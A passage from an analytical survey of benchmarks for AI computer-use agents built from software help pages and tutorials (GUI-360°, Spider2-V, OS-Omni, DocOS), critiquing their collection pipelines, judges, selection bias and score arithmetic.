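| GPT-4o with screenshots | not tested | 75.5% | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini with screenshots | not tested | 66.7% | 46 |

With text alone, GPT-4o failed more than a third of the live tasks, although the pipeline's GPT models had already produced a successful run for every one of them. GPT-4 had the article's steps when it wrote the original calls, while the agents in the test got only the rewritten request, which gave the goal but not the steps. The small model had also trained with the template files used in the test, so its lead over GPT-4o in the text-only test would probably have been smaller on new documents.

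Some of the published step scores are hard to interpret because they don't fit the definition given for them. Wang and colleagues count a step as correct only if the model chooses the right control and the right operation, and also correctly reports whether the task is finished. The step score therefore can't be higher than any of the three separate scores, but GPT-4o's step score is 68.8% and its score for reporting whether the task is finished is 52.1%. The task scores may still have been calculated consistently.

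### GUI-360° and the shrinking role of help pages

GUI-360° grew out of a pipeline for documentation, but hardly any of its tasks come from the vendor's help pages. Mu and colleagues collected 78,153 queries about Word, Excel and PowerPoint: 70,396 from search engines, 7,008 from forums and other websites, and 749 (just under 1%) from help content inside the applications. They used the help content as a source of task descriptions, and their agent had to work out the steps itself.

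The queries are often as vague as "How to make text bold?", so this project also needed template files. A GPT model listed what each query required, such as a table or an image, and the team grouped queries with similar requirements. People then made 66 files by hand (30 for Word, 30 for Excel and six for PowerPoint). Mu and colleagues estimate that these are enough for about 95% of the queries. For each query, a language model used descriptions and screenshots of the files to choose one, then wrote a specific request such as "make the text 'Hello World' bold in the current document".

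The team also generated variants of the queries, bringing the total to 79,075 candidate tasks. Another model call removed about a quarter of these, leaving 59,553. It most often removed tasks that involved a second application or something outside the program, such as a printer. These made up 12% to 16% of the candidates, depending on the application. It also removed tasks that needed an object the template didn't contain, asked for a software update, or didn't describe a definite action.

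### An agent in place of the annotator

In the Word pipeline, a model wrote all the calls before the program started. For GUI-360°, the team built TrajAgent, an agent that looks at the screen before every action. One part of it divides the request into subtasks, and others carry them out. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot with each control marked and a list of those controls from Windows' accessibility interface. It can therefore choose a control from the list instead of estimating its coordinates. It can also respond to unexpected dialogs, which the earlier pipeline could not do.

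Fifteen virtual machines ran the tasks in parallel. GPT-4o tried every task first, and the stronger GPT-4.1 tried the ones GPT-4o failed. A separate call to GPT-4.1 judged each run. It divided the request into several criteria, examined the screenshots, actions and final state, and approved the run only if it met all the criteria. The team then removed any step that lacked an action, a screenshot or other essential data.

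| Stage | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries collected | 27,903 | 28,552 | 21,698 | 78,153 |
| Candidate tasks kept by the filter | 77.0% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Solved by GPT-4o | 16.7% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Solved by GPT-4.1, of those GPT-4o failed | 16.0% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 16.4% |
| Solved by either model | 30.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% |
| Successful runs in the dataset | 7,042 | 5,435 | 4,712 | 17,189 |

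The published counts aren't quite consistent. A 26.1% success rate on 59,553 tasks would give about 15,500 successful runs, fewer than the dataset contains.

Mu and colleagues put 80% of the successful runs in the training set and 20% in the benchmark. The training set has 13,750 runs with 105,368 steps, an average of 7.7 steps per run. The benchmark has 3,439 runs with 26,284 steps. The abstract's figure of more than 1.2 million steps also includes steps from 62,170 failed runs, which average 17.6 steps each and contribute 89% of the total.

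### Actions and tests

TrajAgent can operate the interface like a person, but it can also call functions that change the document directly:

| Type | Actions |
|---|---|
| Any application | Click, type, drag, scroll |
| Word functions | Insert a table; select text, a table or a paragraph; set the font; save as another format |
| Excel functions | Read or insert a table; select a range; set a cell's value; fill cells automatically; reorder columns |
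| PowerPoint functions | Set the slide background; save as another format |

About 81% of the recorded actions use the graphical interface and 19% use functions. The functions make runs shorter and more reliable, but a run that uses them can succeed without showing that the agent could follow the help article. For example, an article on changing the font explains which menu to open, and an agent that calls `set_font` never opens it.

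The benchmark contains three tests, all based on the recorded runs:

- **Grounding.** The model receives a screenshot and the reasoning that TrajAgent wrote for the step, and must give the coordinates of the right control. The answer is correct if the point lies inside the control's recorded outline.
- **Screen parsing.** The model must list every control on a screenshot, with its name and outline.
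- **Action prediction.** The model receives the user's request and a screenshot, and must predict the next action, its arguments, and whether the task is finished. In a second version, it also gets the list of controls.

For screen parsing, the scorer pairs predicted outlines with real ones. A pair counts if the area the two outlines share is more than half the area they cover together. Precision P is the share of predicted controls that find a partner, and recall R is the share of real controls that do. The F1 score combines them:

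F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if a screen has 80 controls and a model predicts 20, of which 16 are right, the model has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 score of 0.32. The benchmark calculates the score for each screen and then averages the scores.

| Model | Grounding | Screen parsing (F1) | Next action, screenshot only | Next action, with control list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 0.019 | 3.1% | 36.7% |
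| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 0.067 | 2.8% | 39.2% |
| o3 | 30.0% | 0.128 | 17.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 0.089 | 8.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.8% | 0.015 | 17.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on GUI-360° | 82.3% | not tested | 50.1% | 25.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, trained for interfaces | 62.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| OmniParser-v2, built for screen parsing | not tested | 0.408 | not tested | not tested |

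GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were very poor at grounding, but they could carry out the recorded runs because TrajAgent gave them the list of controls. The same list raised their action prediction scores more than tenfold.

Even with the list, each of the two models matched fewer than 40% of the recorded actions, although the two had produced all the recordings. This is probably partly because TrajAgent also had a plan of subtasks. The benchmark accepts only the recorded action, so a model that clicks through the font menu is marked wrong if the recorded run used `set_font`.

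Fine-tuning raised Qwen's grounding score from 35.8% to 82.3%, partly because the benchmark resembles the training data. Mu and colleagues say they divided the runs between training and testing, but don't mention keeping the template files separate. With 17,189 runs and only 66 files, most of the files in the benchmark probably appear in the training set too. The six PowerPoint files account for about 785 runs each. The fine-tuned model has also learned TrajAgent's tendencies, such as when to use a function instead of a click, which help it match recorded actions but not necessarily complete tasks.

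The fine-tuned model did half as well at predicting actions when it also received the list of controls. In Excel, its score fell from 45.1% to 7.4%. An Excel screen has 416 controls on average, compared with 78 in Word, and a small model may have trouble finding the right entry in such a long list.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results of a general benchmark for agents on live desktops. In August 2026 it showed Claude Fable 5 scoring 86.0% without being given a list of controls. Long tasks remained much harder, and GPT-5.5 levelled off at around 13% on *OSWorld2.0*. That paper attributes agents' failures to problems such as losing track of constraints and skipping verification, rather than to basic control of the interface.

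### Tasks the collecting model couldn't do

A benchmark made only from successful runs leaves out the tasks that the collecting model failed. Suppose f(x) is the share of tasks of type x before collection, and q(x) is the probability that the pipeline completes and approves such a task. Afterwards, their share is

f_kept(x) = f(x) q(x) / Σ_y f(y) q(y)

where the sum runs over all types of task. Take a collection that is half easy tasks, with a 50% chance of being kept, and half hard ones, with a 5% chance. The pipeline keeps 27.5% of the tasks, close to the rate for GUI-360°, but 91% of those it keeps are easy. A new agent that solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones would score 55% on the original collection and 84% on the filtered one.

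Both projects provide evidence that some of the missing tasks are feasible. Wang and colleagues' small model solved 496 (22%) of the 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed. In GUI-360°, GPT-4.1 solved more than half of the tasks that either model solved. With GPT-4o alone, the dataset would have lost nearly two thirds of its solved Excel and PowerPoint tasks, but less than half of its solved Word tasks. The choice of model therefore affects the benchmark's size and which applications and skills it covers.

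GUI-360° excludes tasks that span several applications before an agent tries them. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), such tasks make up 78% of the 181 total, and agents completed fewer than 21% of them, far below their results within a single application.

One good reason to keep only successful runs is that a correct run shows the task is possible, so agents can't lose points because of an outdated article or a missing table. Another is that training by imitation needs correct examples. Mu and colleagues add that using two models avoids relying too heavily on one. The results for GPT-4.1 support this, although both models come from OpenAI and probably share some weaknesses.

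The argument depends on the judge's accuracy. Mu and colleagues compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 100 randomly chosen runs and found 86% agreement. That figure can overstate the judge's reliability because most runs fail. If the sample resembled the whole collection, a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with people about three quarters of the time. They don't report how many of the 14 disagreements were wrong approvals. If half were, seven of roughly 25 approved runs would be faulty, or more than a quarter of the runs that went into the dataset.

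Later users have had to clean the approved runs again. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) removed steps with invalid actions, too much noise or no visible change before using the runs to train a model that predicts the next screen. A step with no visible change isn't necessarily a mistake, since the Excel function that reads a table changes nothing on the screen.

Better checking would make the approved runs more trustworthy, but it wouldn't recover the tasks that both models failed. Using a stronger model to carry out the tasks can recover some of them. *ANCHOR* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, also kept only successful runs, but its 1,777 desktop runs average 17.2 steps, more than twice the average in GUI-360°.

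The same selection can also limit the agents trained on the data. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, another paper with Microsoft authors, finds that a small share of complex, unusual interactions causes a disproportionate share of agents' failures, and suggests that this is largely because training data is scarce. A pipeline that discards failed runs would make examples of those interactions even scarcer.

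Mu and colleagues published their failed runs, mainly as material for reinforcement learning. The records include the requests and the names of the template files, so other researchers could try the same tasks with a current agent and add the ones it solves to the benchmark. For the tasks that still fail, a person would have to check whether the agent, the request or the judge caused the failure.

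## Spider2-V: official tutorials turned into tasks with a final-state check

Cao and colleagues' Spider2-V runs agents live in a virtual machine and uses a program to inspect the result, whereas GUI-360° compares agents' actions with recorded ones. Most tasks come from official tutorials for professional data software, and some come from two older benchmarks, SheetCopilot and WorkArena. They cover 20 applications, including Airbyte (which copies data between systems), dbt (which transforms data in a warehouse), Airflow and Dagster (which run jobs on a schedule) and Superset (which draws charts).

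Spider2-V's tasks are much harder than changing a phone setting. They involve 2.5 applications on average, and 57% need both the graphical interface and some code or terminal commands.

### From an Airflow tutorial to a task

Ten annotators collected 217 source pages. One is Astronomer's tutorial on running dbt jobs from Airflow. Astronomer sells a hosted version of Airflow, and the tutorial uses Cosmos, an add-on that turns the parts of a dbt project into Airflow tasks.

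The annotator first carried out the whole tutorial in the virtual machine and summarised it in five key steps. Five steps were too many for one task, so the annotator used only the last two. To keep a memorised answer from working, the annotator also replaced the tutorial's sample project with a public one called jaffle-shop and required the job to run at 10:00 every morning.

Next, the annotator wrote the set-up script. It starts from a stored snapshot of the machine and then:

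1. copies an unfinished Airflow project into the machine;
2. starts Airflow's web server;
3. opens the applications that a user would have open;
4. logs in to Airflow through the browser.

The evaluation function first runs the finished workflow and confirms that Airflow reports "success". It then retrieves the workflow's details and compares the dbt tasks, status and schedule with the expected ones. This second check catches workflows that run correctly but at the wrong hour.

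Finally, two other annotators tested the task. They followed the written solution, varied steps that shouldn't matter, and made deliberate mistakes to check that the score was 0. They also checked that the machine always returned to the same starting state. The team kept only tasks that passed every test, so they would probably have found an outdated step of the kind that stayed in UGIF. The whole process took about four hours per task.

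Spider2-V officially has 494 tasks, half with instructions that state only the goal and half with step-by-step instructions. Annotators wrote both versions for each scenario, and the published task counts by difficulty, interface and need for an account are all even. The benchmark therefore probably contains 247 scenarios, each counted twice.

### Checking the result instead of the route

A simpler task comes from one of Google's introductory pages for BigQuery, its data warehouse. This is a shortened version of its record:

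```
instruction   Find out how many Austin bike stations are active
              and save the query results
source        the address of Google's page
config        1. clear the BigQuery workspace
              2. open Chrome
              3. log in to the Google account
evaluator     function   compare_csv
              result     answer.csv, in the virtual machine
              expected   answer_gold.csv, on the host computer
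```

The record contains no screenshots or clicks, whereas UGIF needed both for every step. The agent can write the query in any way that works, because `compare_csv` looks only at the file. Spider2-V has three kinds of check:

| Kind of check | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File comparison | Copies a file out of the virtual machine and compares it with the right answer | The file of bike stations |
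| Information lookup | Asks the application for a setting, or reads it from a web page | The schedule of a data transfer in Airbyte |
| Execution | Runs what the agent built and reads the outcome | The jaffle-shop workflow in Airflow |

The checks don't refer to buttons, so a vendor can rename one without making a correct run fail. The set-up scripts are more fragile, because some click through web pages to log in. The applications inside the virtual machine stay at a fixed version, but about a third of the tasks need a real account with a cloud service such as BigQuery or Snowflake, and those services keep changing.

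The expected answers can also go out of date. If Google updated its data on Austin's bike stations, the stored answer would be wrong. For some tasks, the evaluator fetches the current answer from the internet, but in their conference slides Cao and colleagues still list time-sensitive tasks among those they can't handle.

They also call the annotation expensive and impossible to scale up. The Spider2-V team wrote 170 set-up configurations and 151 evaluation functions. Tasks can share a function (`compare_csv` works for any task that ends in a CSV file), but someone still has to supply the right answer for each task and specify where the function should look. Faulty checking code can reject good work or accept bad work, so the deliberate mistakes were useful.

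A final-state check also doesn't reveal whether the agent used the graphical interface. Spider2-V's main action set accepts any Python code, so an agent can do part of a task, such as searching through files, without using the interface. This is useful for someone automating data work, but as with the functions in GUI-360°, such a success doesn't show that the agent could follow the tutorial.

Live testing is also slow. Cao and colleagues report on the project's code page that GPT-4o averaged 8.7 minutes and $1.64 per task in June 2024. At that rate, running all 494 tasks one after another would take about 72 hours and cost about $810.

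### The same goals with and without the steps

The conference slides show a task in both goal-only and step-by-step form. In the goal-only version, the user has set up a data transfer in Airbyte and wants it to run at 6 p.m. every day. The step-by-step version adds instructions to click the transfer, open "Replication", change the schedule type to "Cron", enter `0 0 18 * * ?` and save. These steps show where the setting is and how to write the time, which a newcomer is unlikely to know.

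The prompt allowed the agent to depart from step-by-step instructions, which is reasonable when only the final state is checked. The last column below is calculated from the percentages, with 247 tasks for each form of instruction.

| Model | Goal only | With steps | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 11.3% | 16.6% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 16.2% | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.1% | 12.1% | 15 |
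| Claude 3 Opus | 5.3% | 10.9% | 14 |

For any one model, a gain of this size could be partly luck, but all four gained by a similar amount. The size of the gain is less certain. *Spider2.0-GUI* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024), which appears to describe an earlier version of the benchmark with 486 tasks, reported preliminary rates of 11% without the steps and 21% with them.

Cao and colleagues call the gain remarkable, but the failures that remained are more informative. GPT-4o still failed 207 of the 247 tasks when the instruction contained a complete solution. A simple model helps to separate missing knowledge from faulty execution. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it knows the steps, with probability k, and carries them out correctly, with probability e. If the two are independent, and written steps supply all the missing knowledge, then:

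success with goal only = k · e

success with steps = e

For GPT-4o, e is 16.2% and k is 11.3/16.2, or about 70%. For Claude 3 Opus, k is about 48%. So GPT-4o usually had enough knowledge to do a task but could seldom carry out the steps. Claude 3 Opus also had trouble with execution, and missing knowledge limited it more than it limited GPT-4o.

These values of k are probably too high for the benchmark as a whole, because they cover only the tasks that an agent was able to execute. Those were mostly short, and an agent may have less knowledge of the long ones. The goal-only agents also had some help, since every agent in this comparison received excerpts from the software's documentation. The written steps weren't always reliable either. In one sample from Cao and colleagues, the goal is to load data into a dataset called `google_ads`, but the steps give the name as `my_google_ads`.

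Other results suggest that agents struggle with execution. GPT-4o completed 38.8% of tasks with at most five steps but only 1.2% of those with more than 15. In a separate test on a subset of tasks, it completed 4.2% using screenshots alone and 12.6% using the accessibility tree, which gives the exact position of each element. Agents that clicked the wrong button often ended up in the wrong window and couldn't get back.

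Under this model, written steps also become more valuable as agents get better at operating software. If k stayed at 70% and e rose to 90%, an agent would complete 63% of tasks from the goal alone and 90% with the steps. The small gap in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how much a current agent would gain from a good tutorial.

### Documentation and example runs

Few users will write out the steps for an agent, but an agent can look for them in the documentation. Cao and colleagues downloaded 21,239 pages from the software's official websites and kept 11,231 after removing irrelevant and broken ones. For each task, a search program picked the four passages closest to the instruction and added them to the prompt.

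On the subset of tasks, the passages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.4% to 14.4%. Each passage contained at most 512 tokens, so the agent saw about 2,000 tokens in total, less than half an average page, and could easily miss part of a procedure. Plain text worked best of the three passage formats tested, but its lead over the other two was only two tasks out of 130.

The latest results on Spider2-V itself seem to be from January 2025. Su, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learn-by-interact*, compared documentation with examples of actual runs:

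| What the agent received | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Retrieved documentation | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved example runs | 16.6% | 16.4% |

To produce the examples, a language model invented tasks from the documentation and attempted them in the software. Microsoft's pipeline would have discarded the many attempts that went wrong, but Su and colleagues had a model write a new instruction to match what each part of a run had actually done. This turned 1,226 runs into 21,525 examples, of which 10,169 passed a quality check.

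The examples helped about ten times as much as the documentation, although both came from the same kind of source. An example pairs a screen with the action someone took on it, so the agent doesn't have to work out which button a sentence in a manual refers to. The system also searched for new examples at every step, using the current screen, whereas it chose the documentation based on the task instruction, so part of the improvement may come from better retrieval.

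These scores are out of date. Su and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, the general desktop benchmark whose virtual machine Spider2-V uses, and it completed 12.4% of the tasks. By October 2025, the agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) had reached 60.1% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people, and scores have risen further since. OSWorld has more everyday applications, so these figures don't carry over directly, but current agents would presumably do far better on Spider2-V than the agents of 2024 did.

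### OS-Omni: documentation as a source of ideas

*OS-Omni*, published in November 2026, applies final-state checks to tasks on six platforms. Its first release has 48 tasks each for Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, plus 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. Thirty graduate students spent about 2,800 hours writing and checking the 300 tasks. That is more than nine hours per task, over twice as long as for Spider2-V, but the tasks are also longer, taking people an average of 68 steps to complete.

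Documentation has a smaller part here. The team used it, along with tutorials, how-to pages and online questions, to find out what people want to do with their software. Annotators who knew the software then designed the tasks. The team kept a task only if it could set up a meaningful starting state and check the result without comparing the agent's actions with a hidden reference path. It made a reference run for each task only to confirm that the task was possible and that the evaluator accepted a correct result.

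Many ordinary tasks fail this test because they involve payments, personal accounts or websites that change. To keep them, the team built 18 applications of its own, including a shop, a bank and a travel agency, and used them in 180 of the 300 tasks. Some of the applications run on a fixed date, so "tomorrow" always means the same day. This avoids Spider2-V's trouble with cloud accounts and time-sensitive tasks. But no vendor has written help articles for these applications, so most of the benchmark can't test whether an agent can follow real ones.

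The checks are also stricter about how agents work. On desktops, the agent's code can move the mouse and type but can't open files or run system commands directly, so the agent has to use the interface. The team's applications log events such as payments and bookings, so the evaluator can catch duplicates. In one run, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. In another, it made the required number of travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

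A checking script can't always account for every acceptable result. The OS-Omni team sends such cases to human reviewers, while in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a model's judgements make up 11.53% of the score.

The team tested nine models. These are the success rates of the best three:

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
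| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop with phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on this average partly because the 12 tasks with a phone get the same total weight as the 48 on each platform. GPT-6 Astra solved one more task overall, 201 against 200.

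All three models beat people on Linux, the system on which Spider2-V and OSWorld run, but do much worse than people on macOS and iOS. A benchmark confined to Linux would therefore overstate these agents' abilities. Some of their remaining mistakes don't show in a screenshot. For example, a document may look finished on the screen but fail the final-state check because the agent never saved it in the required format.

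## DocOS: agents that must find the help article first

DocOS, which Liu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, gives an agent a task in a desktop application. The agent must find the vendor's help page in a browser and then try to follow its instructions. The tasks concern rarely used functions, which a model is less likely to have learned in training. In Spider2-V, by contrast, a search program picked passages from the documentation and added them to the agent's prompt.

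### 817 tasks from software manuals

The team wrote the tasks by hand and collected official documentation for 20 applications. They kept a task only if it met three criteria:

- it agreed with the documentation;
- it was clearly specified and unambiguous;
- a person could carry it out in the real application.

Annotators tried the tasks in the software, and the team removed help pages that were unreachable, unstable or only loosely related to the task. This left 817 of several thousand candidate tasks. In a final check of 160 tasks, 148 (92.5%) met the criteria. At that rate, about 60 of the 817 would not. One published example tells the agent to "enable or disable" Do Not Disturb in the chat program Zulip, so the correct outcome is unclear.

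Each record contains an instruction, the address of the expected help page and the standard steps. This one, shortened, comes from PyCharm, a program for writing Python code:

```
instruction   Extract a selected block of code into a new method
expected      the PyCharm help page on extracting methods
steps         1. select the code
              2. choose Refactor, then Extract Method
              3. name the new function
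              4. choose the variables to pass as parameters
              5. check the preview and click OK
```

DocOS has 265 easy tasks (up to four steps), 298 medium ones (five to seven) and 254 hard ones (eight or more). They are spread very unevenly across 20 applications. PyCharm and IntelliJ IDEA, both made by JetBrains, account for 420 tasks, or just over half. Adding Blender, a 3D graphics program, and Postman, a tool for testing web services, raises the share to 78%. DocOS therefore mainly tests agents on professional tools, and half of it depends on JetBrains manuals.

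### Fifteen steps to search, fifty to act

Every run takes place in a virtual machine with internet access. The agent sees only screenshots and has 16 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and declaring a task impossible. It has 15 steps to find the right page in Microsoft Edge, using ordinary search words, and then 50 steps to carry out the task.

In this second phase, the policy in the agent's cycle has one more input:

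a_t ~ π(g, o_t, m_t, D)

D is the document that the agent found. If it found the wrong one, it starts the second phase with irrelevant instructions.

Liu and colleagues measure the search in two ways. Target URL Inclusion is the share of tasks in which the expected address appears within the address the agent ended on. Hierarchical Path Progress splits both addresses at the slashes, counts how many parts match from the beginning, and divides by the number of parts in the expected address. Take an invented pair:

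```
expected   help.example.com/editor/refactor/rename
reached    help.example.com/editor/refactor/extract
```

The first measure is 0 because the agent ended on the wrong page. The second is 3/4 if the domain counts as a part and 2/3 if it doesn't, which the definition doesn't specify. An address ending in `rename?id=52` would have scored 1 on the first measure, which is designed to ignore anything a server adds to the end.

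An agent can score high on path progress without reaching the right help page. PyCharm's help pages typically sit directly below the front page of its manual, so an agent that opens the front page and stops there scores 0.75 or 0.67.

Both measures also depend on the expected address being right. In a published example about web services in IntelliJ IDEA, the expected address is for a page about score displays in the game engine Godot. In another example, about snapping images into place in Blender's video editor, the agent apparently reached the manual's page on this topic, but the expected address is for a page on a sunbeam filter. These may be mistakes made in preparing the examples, but if the dataset contains similar errors, some successful searches count as failures.

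The third measure, Task Completion Rate, is the share of tasks the agent completes. The main text defines completion by the final state, as in Spider2-V, but the appendix has a prompt for a language model to count the standard steps the agent carried out or very nearly carried out.

The choice of evaluation method affects the result. In one published failure, the agent had to create a folder in PyCharm and mark it as a test folder. It did both, but the evaluation found that it had not clearly completed the last step, which was to check that the folder's icon had changed. The run would presumably have passed a final-state check.

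### With and without the document

The main experiments cover six models. Five were built for operating interfaces, and Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model for text and images. To measure the effect of the documents, Liu and colleagues compared three conditions: no document, a document the agent found itself, and the correct document supplied by the team.

| Model | Right page found | Path progress | Completed, no document | Completed, own search | Completed, correct document |
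|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.48% | 0.56 | 16.70% | 17.31% | 17.98% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.89% | 0.45 | 10.18% | 10.96% | 12.04% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.54% | 0.17 | 5.27% | 5.58% | 5.81% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 3.23% | 0.53 | 4.25% | 4.36% | 4.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.23% | 0.52 | 4.01% | 4.23% | 4.44% |
| Aguvis-7B | 0% | 0 | 1.91% | 1.95% | 2.10% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was the best at finding the right page but one of the worst at carrying out tasks. It found the page 17 times as often as UI-TARS but completed about a quarter as many tasks. Their path progress scores are nearly equal, but for different reasons. Most of Qwen's 0.52 comes from full matches, so when it missed the page it was usually far off. UI-TARS seems to have reached the right manual quite often and then failed to find the page.

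Liu and colleagues conclude that documents are a "critical bridge" to accurate execution, at least for models able to understand them. They report the changes as relative improvements, which makes them look larger. GELab's 10.78% improvement with the correct document, for example, is a rise from 4.36% to 4.83%, or about four more tasks out of 817.

Differences this small could easily be chance. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is

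SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.17 and n = 817, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for a single rate and about 1.9 points for the difference between two independent rates of that size. UI-TARS gained 0.61 points from its own search and 1.28 points in total from the correct document. The largest total gain, 1.86 points for MAI-UI, is 1.2 times its standard error.

The conditions use the same tasks, though, so a paired analysis, which looks only at tasks whose outcome changed, could detect a smaller effect. UI-TARS's net gain is about ten tasks. If the correct document turned ten failures into successes and no successes into failures, ten changes in the same direction would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If it turned 35 failures into successes and 25 successes into failures, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The paper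 doesn't give the results task by task, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

A better argument for a real effect is that all six models did better with their own search than without a document, and better still with the correct one. If documents made no difference, the chance that all six would do better with the correct document than with none would be 1 in 64. Documents probably helped a little, but "critical" is much too strong.

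### Why the gains are so small

Most of these models seldom found the intended page by searching. UI-TARS reached it in 2.48% of tasks, so that page can't have raised its completion rate by more than 2.48 points, though some of the other pages it found may still have been useful. Qwen3-VL-8B often found the intended page, but completed only about one additional task for every 190 in which it did.

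UI-TARS still failed 82% of the tasks when it was given the correct document and didn't have to search for it. In the simple model applied earlier to Spider2-V, the chance k that UI-TARS already knew the steps would be 16.70/17.98, or 93%. That seems implausibly high for tasks chosen because models wouldn't know how to do them.

The wording of the instructions may be part of the explanation. One Blender instruction is to create an armature "by clearing the scene, centering the 3D cursor, switching to Front view", adding a bone and zooming in. Although it omits the keyboard shortcuts, the instruction lists all five steps from the help page in order, so an agent without the document still has most of the procedure. Such instructions fall between goal-only and step-by-step ones, and they understate the value of documentation.

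Liu and colleagues argue that poor searching is the main problem for MAI-UI and GELab, since the correct document helped them most, while UI-TARS and Qwen have trouble with long documents. But having the correct document instead of searching for it raised MAI-UI's score by 1.08 points and UI-TARS's by 0.67, and a difference of 0.41 points is too small to support separate explanations.

### Averages that don't match the tasks

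The overall scores don't follow from the scores for each difficulty level. With its own search, UI-TARS completed 30.86% of easy tasks, 17.32% of medium ones and 13.08% of hard ones. Weighted by the published number of tasks, that gives

(265 × 30.86% + 298 × 17.32% + 254 × 13.08%) / 817 ≈ 20.4%

The reported average of 17.31% is 3.1 points too low, an error five times the gain from searching. The reported averages for the other five models are also too low.

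A different set of tasks would explain most of this. With 81 easy, 179 medium and 260 hard tasks, UI-TARS's three scores correspond to 25, 31 and 34 completed tasks. That makes 90 of 520, which rounds to the reported average of 17.31%. The same task counts reproduce every score and average for MAI-UI, GUI-Owl and Qwen3-VL-8B, but not for GELab or Aguvis. So at least four models were apparently scored on 520 tasks, half of them hard. The published benchmark has only 254 hard tasks, so the team may have revised the tasks or their difficulty levels between the scoring and the published version. With 520 tasks, the standard error for UI-TARS rises to about 1.7 points.

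The no-document score for UI-TARS, 16.70%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of either 520 or 817. It could be an average over several runs, but if it comes from a different set of tasks, the comparison between conditions is unreliable.

The text on task length is also hard to reconcile with the tables. Liu and colleagues report that most models passed nearly 100% of single-step tasks with documents, but often close to 0% without them. Beyond four steps, almost all models reportedly fell to nearly 0%. Yet UI-TARS completed 17.32% of medium tasks and 13.08% of hard ones, all of which have at least five steps.

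UI-TARS's gain of 0.61 points also raises doubts about the single-step result, because it amounts to about five of the 817 tasks. If documents turned almost certain failure into almost certain success on single-step tasks, and did no harm elsewhere, DocOS can contain only about five such tasks. The contrast therefore either rests on very few tasks or comes from a different calculation.

### Stronger models with supplied instructions

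The six models have 4 to 8 billion parameters. An appendix adds Qwen3-VL-32B, which found the right page for 45.66% of tasks and completed 6.21%, two percentage points more than the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. All of these models are far weaker than the strongest agents of 2026. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of them on DocOS, completes about a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, while Claude Fable 5 completes 86%.

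No one seems to have reported results for stronger models on DocOS itself. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they couldn't compare their work with DocOS because it wasn't publicly available. However, the DocOS paper links to a public repository for its data and code.

Instead, they paired each of 360 OSWorld tasks and 169 scientific software tasks with one tutorial. For 110 of the OSWorld tasks, an annotator had found a tutorial online and completed the task by following it. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other tutorials after searching the web and seeing each task's first screen. The agents received the tutorials directly, so these results correspond to the supplied-document condition in DocOS.

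Two other projects tested written instructions in a similar way. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu et al., 2025) added short plans to the prompt of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu et al., 2026) used a language model to write manuals for live websites from successful runs that people had corrected where necessary.

| Tasks | Model | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
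| OSWorld | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.8% | 27.6% to 30.8% |
| OSWorld | Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 45.6% |
| OSWorld | Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| OSWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| Scientific software | Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.8% | 36.1% |
| Scientific software | Qwen3.8-27B | 29.0% | 44.2% |
| Live websites | Claude 4.5 | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Live websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.9% | 49.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11 points here and less than half a point on DocOS. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues used a separate model for grounding. Qwen only had to describe the next click, and the other model located it on the screen, so Qwen could act correctly on more of what it read. The tutorials also fitted the tasks more closely than a general help page does. But even on the 110 tasks with ordinary online tutorials, Qwen's success rate rose from 55.9% to 61.5%.

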